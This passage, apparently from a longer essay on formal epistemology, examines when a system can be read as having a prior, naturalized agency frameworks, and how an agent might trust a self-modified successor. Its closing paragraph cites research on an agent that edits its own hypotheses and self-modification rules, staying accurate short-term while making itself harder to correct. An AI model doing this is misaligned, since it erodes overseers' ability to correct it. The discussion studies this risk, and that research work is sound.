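An overwriter has no part that contains its prior, and a brain has no labelled books at all. Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021), in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, ask when an observer can treat the internal states of such a system as beliefs. They describe the system as a machine with a set of states, a set of possible inputs, and a rule for how each input changes the state. To interpret the machine, the observer chooses

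- a set of hypotheses;
- a model, m(s | h), which gives the probability of input s if hypothesis h is true;
- an interpretation map, b(h | y), which gives the probability of h that the observer assigns to state y.

The observer can't choose these freely, because the machine's transitions must match Bayesian updating. Suppose the machine is in state y, receives input s and moves to state y′. If the hypotheses concern something that doesn't change, such as the kind of coin, the consistency equation is

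b(h | y) × m(s | h) = b(s | y) × b(h | y′).

Here b(s | y) is the probability of the input according to the belief at y, which is the sum of b(h | y) × m(s | h) over all the hypotheses. If this isn't zero, we can divide by it to get

b(h | y′) = b(h | y) × m(s | h) / b(s | y).

This is Bayes' rule. The belief at the new state must be the belief at the old state conditioned on the input.

One of their examples is a machine that counts heads and tails separately. Suppose an observer interprets it as a coin-watcher with a prior of 0.1 for the two-headed coin. After two heads and no tails, the map assigns 4/13 to the two-headed coin and 9/13 to the fair one, so the probability of another head is 4/13 + 9/26 = 17/26. For the two-headed coin, the left side of the equation is 4/13 × 1 and the right side is 17/26 × 8/17, and both equal 4/13. The equation also holds in every other state, since each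 head doubles the odds of the two-headed coin and any tail reduces them to zero.

The equation also holds if the observer starts the map at 0.5. The belief in the two-headed coin is then 4/5 after two heads and 8/9 after three, and each head still doubles the odds. Any starting value between 0 and 1 works, because the equation fixes only how the belief changes from one state to the next.

Virgo and colleagues interpret the same counter in two other ways. In one, the coin's chance of landing heads, x, could be anything from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely at first. After a heads and b tails, the belief gives each x a weight proportional to xᵃ(1 − x)ᵇ. Another head multiplies this by x, which is exactly the weight for a + 1 heads. In the other, the coin lands heads either 75% or 25% of the time. The odds on the 75% coin are then 3 to the power of a − b, because each head triples them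 and each tail divides them by three. (The formula as printed gives two probabilities that add up to 1/2.)

The table shows the probability of heads on the next toss under four interpretations of this one machine.

| Hypotheses and prior | At the start | After 3 heads | After 13 heads and 10 tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair or two-headed, 0.1 for two-headed | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.5 |
| Fair or two-headed, 0.5 for two-headed | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.5 |
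| 75% or 25% heads, equally likely | 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Any chance of heads, equally likely | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.56 |

A machine that remembers only the last toss allows much less. After one head, a second head leaves it in the same state, so the second head can't change the belief that the observer assigns to the machine. Every hypothesis with positive probability must then give heads the same chance, so no toss can favour one hypothesis over another. The machine therefore can't learn about a fixed coin under any interpretation that treats both results as possible.

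If a belief gives an input zero probability, the equation allows any belief after that input. An observer could therefore say that the counter is certain the coin is two-headed until the first tail, and certain it is fair from then on. This interpretation passes the test, even though it looks like replacing a prior, because conditionalization can't reverse a certainty. Virgo and colleagues mention stricter definitions that would require the belief after such an input to make sense.

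Randomness makes the approach hard to apply to a brain. For machines with discrete states, Virgo and colleagues show that if any input might move the machine from any state to any other, however improbably, an interpretation must assign every state the same belief. If the counter had a one-in-a-billion chance of jumping to an arbitrary state at each toss, it would have no informative interpretation. The equation also requires exact Bayesian updating, and they leave approximate updating to future work.

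### Adding actions and goals

A machine's actions can narrow the choice of interpretation. In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (Biehl and Virgo, 2022), the observer also chooses rewards, and the machine must take the best action according to the belief assigned to its state. (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a standard model of acting on incomplete information.) The coin-watcher's earlier bet wins 3 if the coin is two-headed and loses 2 if it isn't, so accepting is best only if the probability of a two-headed coin is above 0.4. If the counter refuses this bet after two heads but accepts it after three, the prior must be between 1/13 and 1/7, which allows 0.1 but not 0.5.

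However, the rewards in this approach are part of the interpretation and needn't correspond to anything physical. If the observer changes the stakes to a gain of 0.6 and a loss of 3.6, a prior of 0.5 also fits, because of the same trade-off between probability and utility as before. The beliefs don't have to be true either. An interpretation depends only on the machine, so it can be consistent even if the machine's surroundings are nothing like the model.

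An observer who sees only the machine's behaviour has even more freedom in how to interpret it. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) build on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, the practice of treating a system as if it had beliefs and aims. They interpret a system as trying to succeed at something at least once, and accept any combination of environment and goal for which its behaviour is optimal. Every system has at least one such interpretation, and the same system can have very different ones.

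In one example, a system has a good chance, say 0.9, of succeeding on its first move. If it succeeds, it enters environment X, where action A would bring a second success. If it fails, it enters environment Y, where action B would bring a first success. The system can't tell X from Y, but it should choose B because it needs only one success. An observer could say that the system gives X a probability of 0.9 but has nothing left to gain there, or that it is certain of being in Y. In the second description, the system conditions on its own failure, which it never observed, but both descriptions fit its behavior.

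The companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), likewise considers only outward behaviour. Such behaviour doesn't distinguish Pruss's overwriter from the record-keeper until one of them has to revise its prior.

### What looks like a change of prior

When an observer says that a counting machine has changed its prior, the machine itself may have changed. For example, a cosmic ray might change the heads count from 0 to 3 before anyone tosses the coin. If the observer has been using a prior of 0.1 for a two-headed coin, that probability rises to 8/17 without any evidence. Anyone who can read the count can confirm that it changed. But the machine is now in the same state that three heads would have produced, so only its history makes this a change of prior rather than an update. A record-keeper whose prior changed this way would still have an empty book of observations.

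The observer's interpretation could also have failed while the machine worked as designed. Suppose the machine's count of heads stops at 10. Ten heads in a row bring the odds on the two-headed coin to 1,024 to 9, and an eleventh should double them, but the machine stays in the same state. It is much simpler to say that the interpretation fits only the first ten heads than to say that the machine lowered its prior just enough to cancel the new evidence.

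The machine may instead have made an ordinary update under another interpretation. Suppose it displays a forecast for the next toss, and the observer thinks it considers only the 75% and 25% coins. No mixture of those gives heads a probability above 0.75. After three heads the display shows 0.8, so the observer concludes that the machine has thought of a new kind of coin. But it would also show 0.8 if it had treated every possible chance of heads as equally likely from the start.

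An observer can't explain away every change in this way, because an interpretation map must fit every transition the machine could make, whereas superconditioning has to account for only a single shift in probabilities. The choice of map also matters to anyone who identifies agents by their preferences, because two observers could agree on everything the machine did and still disagree about whether a new agent has appeared.

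### Reading back one's own assumptions

A commenter on an essay by Demski about the foundations of decision theory warns against what the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith calls an inscription error. A theorist makes this error by projecting assumptions onto a system and then treating them, or their consequences, as independent discoveries about it. The commenter suspects that a utility function over the physical world is the wrong concept for understanding agents that are part of that world. People often use Dutch book arguments to support that concept, but the commenter thinks these arguments probably fail for such agents because they assume a view from nowhere and unlimited computation.

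The counter shows how the error could arise with priors. If an observer assigns 0.1 to its starting state, the state it reaches after three heads will correspond to 8/17. The observer does discover that the counter's transitions fit a doubling of the odds with each head, which isn't true of a machine that remembers only the last toss. But the observer supplied both the 0.1 and the idea that the counts are about coins. The same counter could be used to count visitors entering and leaving a museum without any change inside it.

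Others would reply with Dennett's proposal. As Biehl and Virgo describe it, we should treat a system as an agent if doing so predicts its behaviour better than physics alone does. On this view, a system has a prior of 0.1 if interpreting it that way is useful, and no further fact about its inner workings is needed.

An observer can choose which interpretation of a system to try, but whether it fits depends on the system. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) prove in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* that if a system can keep itself or its surroundings within some target range, an observer can interpret it as having beliefs about its environment and updating them. The beliefs may be trivial, and another observer might attribute different ones, but Virgo and colleagues regard the patterns that make an interpretation possible as real properties of the system.

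We can also reject some interpretations that are consistent with a system's behavior because they aren't useful. McGregor and colleagues point out that any deterministic system can be described as believing that it will fail unless it acts exactly as it does. They doubt that this would ever be a fruitful explanation, though their framework can't yet rank interpretations. One clear fault is that an observer can't use this description to predict anything without already knowing how the system behaves.

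But interpretations with different priors can be equally useful. A prior of 0.1 with the original stakes predicts the same bets as a prior of 0.5 with the adjusted stakes. If having a prior is only a matter of being usefully interpreted as having one, then the counter has neither prior in particular, so it can't have changed from one to the other.

That seems right for the counter but not for a record-keeper, whose stored prior an engineer can alter. If changing the stored number changes all the machine's answers to match, the number functions as a prior. This test could have failed, so the engineer isn't just imposing an interpretation on the machine. Someone who judges interpretations by their usefulness can count this as another successful prediction, so the two sides need not disagree about the record-keeper. Virgo and colleagues also leave open that a wider context might favour one interpretation,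 for example if a device's designer intended it or evolution selected for it.

These interpretations have a further limit when the reasoner is a person. McGregor and colleagues note that someone can believe a jar holds seven biscuits without believing that the square of the number of biscuits is 49. Their framework can't separate the two beliefs, so it has the same problem with calculation as the standard model.

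If people are mostly overwriters, as Pruss suspects, a person's brain may not show which of several priors they started with. To find out whether they have changed their prior, we would then have to rely on evidence of what they said and did earlier, such as a diary.

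## Models that place the reasoner inside its world

Someone who reads in her old diary that she once gave a coin a different probability learns a fact about her own prior. This is also a fact about the world, since she is part of it. The standard model doesn't represent such facts, so it treats a change of prior as a modeller's change to the agent rather than an event in the agent's world.

A naturalized account of agency treats the agent, its beliefs and its computation as parts of the world it reasons about. To describe a change of prior as an event, such an account needs at least four things:

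- propositions about the agent's own beliefs and acts, such as "tomorrow my prior for a two-headed coin will be 0.5";
- a set of hypotheses that fits inside the agent, although the agent is much smaller than the world;
- a place for computation, including what the agent hasn't yet worked out;
- a rule for when the agent should trust or preserve a successor whose beliefs differ from its own.

### Why each requirement is hard to meet

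An agent that can reason about its own acts may know in advance what it will do, which makes it hard to consider doing anything else. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that wants only money and must choose between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. If it is certain it will take the $10 and evaluates each act by conditioning on that act, evaluating the $5 requires dividing by a probability of zero. Similarly, an agent certain it will never change its prior can't use conditional probabilities to work out what would happen if it did.

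Agents that rely on proofs can do worse. Suppose the agent looks for proofs about what each choice would bring, takes the $5 if it proves that this brings more, and otherwise takes the $10. If it proved the statement "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get $0", it would take the $5 and get $5. The part about the $10 would also be true, because in logic a conditional counts as true when its first half is false. So a proof of the statement would make it true. By Löb's theorem, if a system can prove that a proof of P would make P true, it can prove P. Given enough time to search, the agent therefore finds a proof of the statement and takes the $5.

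The second requirement is hard because an agent can't store a complete description of a world that contains it, so its hypotheses usually don't include the true world. Bayesian updating still guarantees that the agent's predictions are never much worse overall than those of a hypothesis with a substantial starting weight. If that weight is 0.1, the agent assigns any sequence of evidence at least a tenth of the probability that the hypothesis assigns it. But the agent's beliefs may never settle. Suppose a coin is fair and the agent considers only two hypotheses, that it lands heads 75% of the time or 25% of the time. The odds between them depend only on the difference between the numbers of heads and tails. Over a long run of tosses, that difference keeps swinging between large positive and large negative values, so the agent keeps switching between near certainty in one wrong hypothesis and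 near certainty in the other.

Computation causes a similar problem. No computable probability assignment is consistent with all the consequences of a sufficiently rich mathematical theory, so an agent that starts with a computable prior over mathematics and conditions on each theorem it proves has no correct hypothesis. Demski and Garrabrant report that its beliefs oscillate wildly instead of approaching reasonable estimates, unless someone restricts the subject matter and designs the prior carefully. This fits Garber's comparison of his own model to a hand-held calculator.

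The fourth requirement follows from the other three. Demski and Garrabrant call Bayesian updating the main way we know to think of an agent as "one unified agent" over time. If an agent inside the world can't learn by updating alone, its later selves may work against its earlier ones. They also see no deep difference between such an agent building a successor that shares its goals and keeping its own goals the same, because its future self is another part of its environment. An agent about to change its prior is then in much the same position as someone deciding whether to let another person manage their affairs.

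### Richness and austerity

Herrmann (2023), in *Naturalizing Decision Theory*, looks for a model in which an agent can see herself both as making decisions and as part of nature. He sets two conditions for a view known as subjective naturalism. Richness requires the model to include all of the agent's reasoning, and the agent to have beliefs and desires about herself just as she does about anything else. Austerity requires the model to leave out whatever she is certain is impossible. Both conditions concern nature as she sees it, so her model can include angels if she thinks they might exist.

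Savage's framework fails both conditions. It isn't rich enough because it gives the agent probabilities for states but not for her own acts, and leaves out how she comes to believe that certain acts are available. It also isn't austere enough, because she has to rank every function from states to outcomes. With ten states and ten outcomes there are ten billion of these, and one might bring nuclear war if it rains tomorrow and peace if it doesn't. Jeffrey objected that she could take such an act seriously only by changing her beliefs about the causes of war and weather, which are among the beliefs her ranking should measure.

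The Jeffrey–Bolker framework does better on both conditions. Its propositions can describe the agent's own acts and beliefs, such as "tomorrow I will be more confident of rain". The agent combines propositions using only "not", "and" and "or", so she never has to imagine that rain causes a war. This changes which preferences are coherent. An agent might prefer receiving a billion dollars in the post to having fine weather next week. In Savage's theory, she must then prefer a gamble between war and the money to a gamble between war and fine weather at the same odds. In Jeffrey's, she can prefer "war or fine weather" to "war or the money", because each proposition keeps its own probability. If she gives war a probability of 0.001, fine weather 0.5 and the money one in a million, the chance of war is 0.2% given "war or fine weather" and 99.9% given "war or the money".

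Jeffrey's framework can treat a change of prior as an event. Suppose the coin-watcher gives a probability of 0.01 to a cosmic ray changing its stored prior that the coin is two-headed from 0.1 to 0.5. It can judge how bad this would be and plan to check its error log. Since the ray would reveal nothing about the coin, the coin-watcher's probability for two heads, conditional on a hit, is still 0.1. If the ray does hit, the coin-watcher's probability becomes 0.5. It could foresee this change, but conditioning its old assignment doesn't produce the new one. The framework has one fixed assignment and no rule for replacing it.

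The two conditions also require the model to change when the reasoner becomes aware of something new. Before the doctor thinks of the drug, it doesn't belong in her model, because she can't yet consider it. Once she thinks of it, richness requires the model to include it. Neither condition determines what probability she should give it.

### Control over a prior

Herrmann finds a gap in Jeffrey's framework too. The agent can rank both "I take the bet" and "the coin is two-headed", but the framework doesn't represent how she identifies the first as something she can choose. He proposes that an agent takes herself to control a set of alternatives if their probabilities track how desirable she finds them, a condition he calls desirability tracking.

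Suppose someone offers the coin-watcher the same bet at different stakes. Whenever one option is more desirable, it is confident that it will choose that option. But its probability that the coin is two-headed stays at 0.1 whatever the stakes. It therefore takes itself to control whether it accepts the bet, but not whether the coin is two-headed. The only alternatives this account needs are those the agent is uncertain about, so the agent can consistently believe that natural laws determine everything it does.

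This slogan is probably too permissive. A wishful thinker who grows more confident of sunshine whenever he wants it would count as believing he controls the weather, though he would deny it. The same example shows why control over a prior can be bad. If the coin-watcher were more likely to adopt priors it would enjoy believing, it would control its prior in this sense but have no reason to trust the result. Alice had a similar problem when she could escape her plans by "discovering" a convenient prior. Control over a prior is safe only if the agent wants the prior to be accurate.

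Herrmann sets aside the limits on real reasoners and considers only agents whose beliefs are always coherent. Much as Garber does, he lets an agent learn the result of a computation by including worlds that she considers possible even if logic rules them out. The model is still too large for a real agent to hold.

### A prior over whole universes

AIXI's hypotheses concern only the environment. The agents in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* consider hypotheses about whole universes, each of which also specifies how the agent itself will probably act. Let h be the history so far, a the agent's next action, and e its next percept, which is an observation together with a reward. A universe λ gives the action a probability λ(a | h) and the percept a probability λ(e | h, a). The agent starts with a prior weight for each universe and predicts its own action with a self-model, which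 averages over all of them:

ρ(a | h) = Σ w(λ | h) × λ(a | h).

After acting, it updates the weights on its own action:

w(λ | h, a) = w(λ | h) × λ(a | h) / ρ(a | h).

It then predicts the percept with an environment model that uses the new weights, and updates again when the percept arrives:

ρ(e | h, a) = Σ w(λ | h, a) × λ(e | h, a)

w(λ | h, a, e) = w(λ | h, a) × λ(e | h, a) / ρ(e | h, a).

AIXI does not update on its own action. To see the difference this makes, suppose an agent plays one round of the prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. The agent gives equal weight to two universes. Each player independently cooperates with probability 0.9 in the cooperative universe and 0.1 in the uncooperative one.

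| The agent's action | Weight of the cooperative universe after acting | Probability that the copy cooperates | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 0.9 | 0.82 | 2.46 |
| Defect | 0.1 | 0.18 | 1.72 |

The agent cooperates because its own cooperation is evidence that the copy will too. An agent that updated only on percepts would assign a probability of 0.5 to the copy cooperating, whichever action it chose itself. It would expect 1.5 from cooperating and 3 from defecting, so it would defect. Philosophers disagree about whether an act's value should depend on what it is evidence for or only on what it causes. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* adopts the first view, known as evidential decision theory.

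To choose a policy, the agent sets its self-model aside, uses the environment model to predict the results of every policy π, and selects the one with the highest expected reward. The probability of a history under π is the product of π(a | h) × ρ(e | h, a) over all its steps. This requires ρ to give every history and action some probability, a condition called a grain of uncertainty. Including one universe in which everything happens at random is enough to meet this condition. The agent can then consider taking the $5 without dividing by zero. But Demski and Garrabrant point out that adding uncertainty doesn't make such reasoning sensible, since an agent might always go left because it thinks it would go right only if a cosmic ray had made it insane.

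The main theorem about prediction concerns the true universe ν, which combines the real environment with the agent's actual policy. Suppose that, for some constant C > 0, ρ(h) ≥ C × ν(h) for every history h. This holds whenever the true universe has positive prior weight. Then, with probability 1, the agent's predictions about the whole future, including its own actions, approach the true probabilities. An agent initially unsure how it will behave therefore eventually predicts itself accurately. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* also proves that groups of agents meeting this condition approach an equilibrium in which each agent's policy is nearly optimal given its own beliefs about the universe.

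However, the true universe depends on the agent's prior, because the prior affects the policy. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agent and its copy both give the cooperative universe a weight of 0.5 and cooperate, as players usually would in that universe. If they gave it a weight of 0.01 instead, each would expect 0.5 from cooperating and about 1.40 from defecting, so both would defect, as players usually would in the other universe.

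When a reasoner is part of the world it models, it is harder to say that one prior is more accurate than another. Priors about a coin are easy to compare because the coin doesn't depend on anyone's prior. But when a prior is partly about the agent and its copies, changing the prior can change the facts it describes. Demski and Garrabrant compare this to mapping a road whose builders will see the map and build the road to prove the map wrong.

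It is also hard to ensure that the true universe has any prior weight. If two agents each consider only certain policies for the other, the best reply to those policies may be one that neither considered. Adding it to one agent's hypotheses can change that agent's own best policy, which may then be missing from the other's hypotheses. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* constructs classes of universes that avoid this problem and include every computable universe. One construction uses a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult it, and answers at random when any definite answer would lead to a contradiction. Agents built this way need unlimited computing power, so their hypotheses don't fit inside a real agent.

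The prior over universes stays fixed. In one of those universes, the agent might act on one prior until Tuesday and on another afterwards, and an observer using the original weights could come to predict the change. But from Tuesday on, the agent would no longer use those weights, and the theory has no rule for whether the agent should allow the change. The problem of changing a prior now arises for beliefs about universes instead of beliefs about the environment.

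### Sets of distributions and programs that run

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed infra-Bayesian physicalism, which starts from the problem that an agent's hypotheses usually leave out the true world. In the AXRP podcast interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy discusses an agent that sees one bit a day and has hypotheses about the bits on even days but no idea about those on odd days. A Bayesian agent still has to assign probabilities to the odd-day bits. If these are wrong, a hypothesis that predicts the even-day bits correctly can lose to one that predicts them badly but comes closer on the odd-day bits. The agent may then fail to learn about the even days because of its ignorance about the odd ones.

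In the simplest version of Kosoy's theory, a hypothesis is a convex set of probability distributions, meaning a set that contains every mixture of its members. It can specify the even bits and leave the odd ones open by including every distribution for them. The agent judges each policy by its lowest expected utility across the set and picks the policy with the highest minimum. Suppose the coin-watcher's set allows any probability from 0.3 to 0.7 for the two-headed coin. The bet that wins 3 or loses 2 then has an expected utility between −0.5 and 1.5, so the agent refuses it. An agent that averaged the set to 0.5 would accept. Kosoy's agent is more cautious, but its expected utility is guaranteed to be at least the minimum it calculated as long as the truth lies somewhere in the set, so its hypotheses can leave most of the world unspecified.

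The physicalist part of the theory removes the boundary between the agent and the world. For an agent like AIXI, the laws of physics aren't a complete hypothesis, because a complete one also needs rules for translating particles into what the agent's camera shows. Kosoy thinks this leads to strange reasoning. Suppose someone throws a towel over the camera and all the pixels turn black. That event is simple from the agent's point of view, so the hypothesis that the laws of physics change whenever the pixels are all black is only slightly more complex than ordinary physics. A physicist would dismiss that hypothesis immediately, since nothing in physics singles out that camera.

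Kosoy's hypotheses describe the universe from the outside. Each is a joint belief about the possible histories of the physical universe and the possible outputs of every program. An agent that hasn't calculated whether the millionth digit of π is a 7 can therefore be uncertain about it, just as it can be about whether it will rain. An operation called the bridge transform determines which programs the universe is running by comparing how the physical universe would look if a program output 0 with how it would look if the program output 1. If the two look completely different, as when a computer displays the result, the universe is running that program. If they look the same, there is no reason to think the universe is running it.

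The agent finds itself in the universe by the same method. Its source code is a program that takes a history of observations and returns an action. If, under a hypothesis, the physical universe would look different depending on what that code returned for the input "red room", then the hypothesis implies that the agent will see a red room. The number of copies of the agent makes no difference, and Kosoy thinks there is no good way to count them. For example, it isn't clear whether a computer that calculates every byte twice to guard against errors is running one copy or two.

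If an agent is identified by its source code, and its prior is part of that code, then changing the prior makes a new agent. Kosoy told AXRP that one can view modifying an agent as a special case of destroying it. As a general account of identity, the source-code criterion is too strict in the same way as telling agents apart by their preferences over policies. Its answer also depends on where the programmer put the prior. If the coin-watcher received 0.1 as its first input instead of having it in its code, an engineer could change the input to 0.5 without changing the program.

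The prior over hypotheses is again fixed. Kosoy would use one that favours simple hypotheses. She describes the formalism as updateless, so the earlier objections to updateless agents with bad priors also apply here. Using sets makes some bad priors less harmful, because the agent doesn't need an exact probability for everything, but the sets it starts with still matter.

The table shows how far each proposal meets the first three requirements.

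| Proposal | Own beliefs and acts | Hypotheses that fit inside the agent | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jeffrey–Bolker with Herrmann's account of control | Ordinary propositions | No, since Herrmann sets such limits aside | The agent can learn its results |
| Embedded Bayesian agents | Part of every hypothesis | No, since the universal version needs unlimited computation | No limits |
| Infra-Bayesian physicalism | Found through the agent's source code | Partly, since a set can leave much of the world open | The agent can be uncertain about its results |

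Kosoy thinks researchers can begin to study self-improvement with a simpler version of her theory that leaves out the physicalist part. Most formal work on trusting a successor is separate from all three proposals.

### Trusting a successor

In *Seeking Collaborators*, a description of a research project on self-modification, a set of properties "tiles" if, when both an agent and its successor have them, no self-modification the agent chooses will change them. The difficulty is that the agent must trust its successor without being able to predict everything the successor will do. Demski and Garrabrant compare this to planning a driving route through a new city and trusting your later self with the individual steps.

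Early work considered agents that act only on what they can prove. Suppose such an agent reasons in a formal system T and wants to build a successor that also acts on proofs in T. To approve the successor without checking each of its future proofs, the agent would have to prove, for every claim P that the successor might act on,

if T proves P, then P is true.

By Löb's theorem, a formal system T can prove "if T proves P, then P is true" only if it can already prove P. If T could prove this for every claim, it could prove that 0 = 1 and would be inconsistent. So a consistent agent that reasons in T, and approves only successors whose reasoning it can prove reliable, can't give general approval to a successor that also reasons in T. It can approve one that uses a weaker system that T can prove reliable, but that successor would have to build one with an even weaker system.

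Trusting a successor without proof has its own danger, which Demski and Garrabrant call the procrastination paradox. Suppose an agent has to press a button at some point, and each day it trusts tomorrow's self to get it done. It can put the job off every day and never press the button.

Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that the Löbian obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities, but add that he didn't prove such agents would preserve their properties. According to *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, their theorem shows that if an agent using the first version of updateless decision theory has a coherent prior and is logically omniscient, it never strictly prefers to modify itself. *Tiling Without Omniscience* tries to replace omniscience with a weaker condition on how the agent estimates logical claims.

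Even if it did not assume omniscience, such a theorem would explain only why an agent keeps its prior. The agent judges each possible modification by its present prior, as it does in the argument from expected accuracy, so an agent with a dogmatic prior could satisfy the theorem and keep that prior forever. A rule for changing priors would also have to identify when the successor's judgment is better than the agent's own.

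No rule can identify all of these cases without mistakes. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, consider a test that takes an agent's program and a proposed replacement, always finishes, and either accepts or rejects the replacement. Suppose a program scores 1 if it outputs 1 on some fixed input and 0 otherwise, and the agent's present program scores 0. Someone can write a replacement that runs the test on itself, outputs 0 if the test accepts it, and outputs 1 if the test rejects it. The test therefore either accepts a program that isn't an improvement or rejects one that is. Even a randomized test can't be right at least two-thirds of the time in every case, and no procedure can always find an improvement in a list of proposals that contains one.

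The result still allows tests that are safe but miss some improvements. A test that rejects every change never accepts a bad one, and a reasoner that refuses to ever change its prior is in effect using that test. The troublesome program is also contrived, since it works only by running the test on itself. A person who lowers an optimistic forecast after learning about a gene isn't adopting such a program. But a rival who knew how an agent decides which changes to accept could design one, much as the predictor in Chicken exploited Alice's way of revising her prior.

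Moser and colleagues show that a reliable procedure is possible if it runs each program for a limited time and considers a limited number of proposals, but its guarantee covers only the score within that time limit. They construct a series of replacements in which every step raises this time-limited score and lowers the true one. An agent that revised its prior many times, checking only its recent forecasts each time, could get steadily worse in the same way.

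*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) models an agent whose state includes its family of hypotheses, its updating rule and its rule for accepting changes to itself. The agent may be able to edit all three. The danger is that it can keep performing well in the short term while making itself harder to correct later. Suppose the coin-watcher deletes the two-headed coin from its hypotheses to save memory. Its forecast of heads on the next toss falls only from 0.55 to 0.5, but after that no number of heads can make it suspect a two-headed coin. A rule for trusting successors therefore has to depend on what a successor could still learn, as well as on how accurate its beliefs are now.
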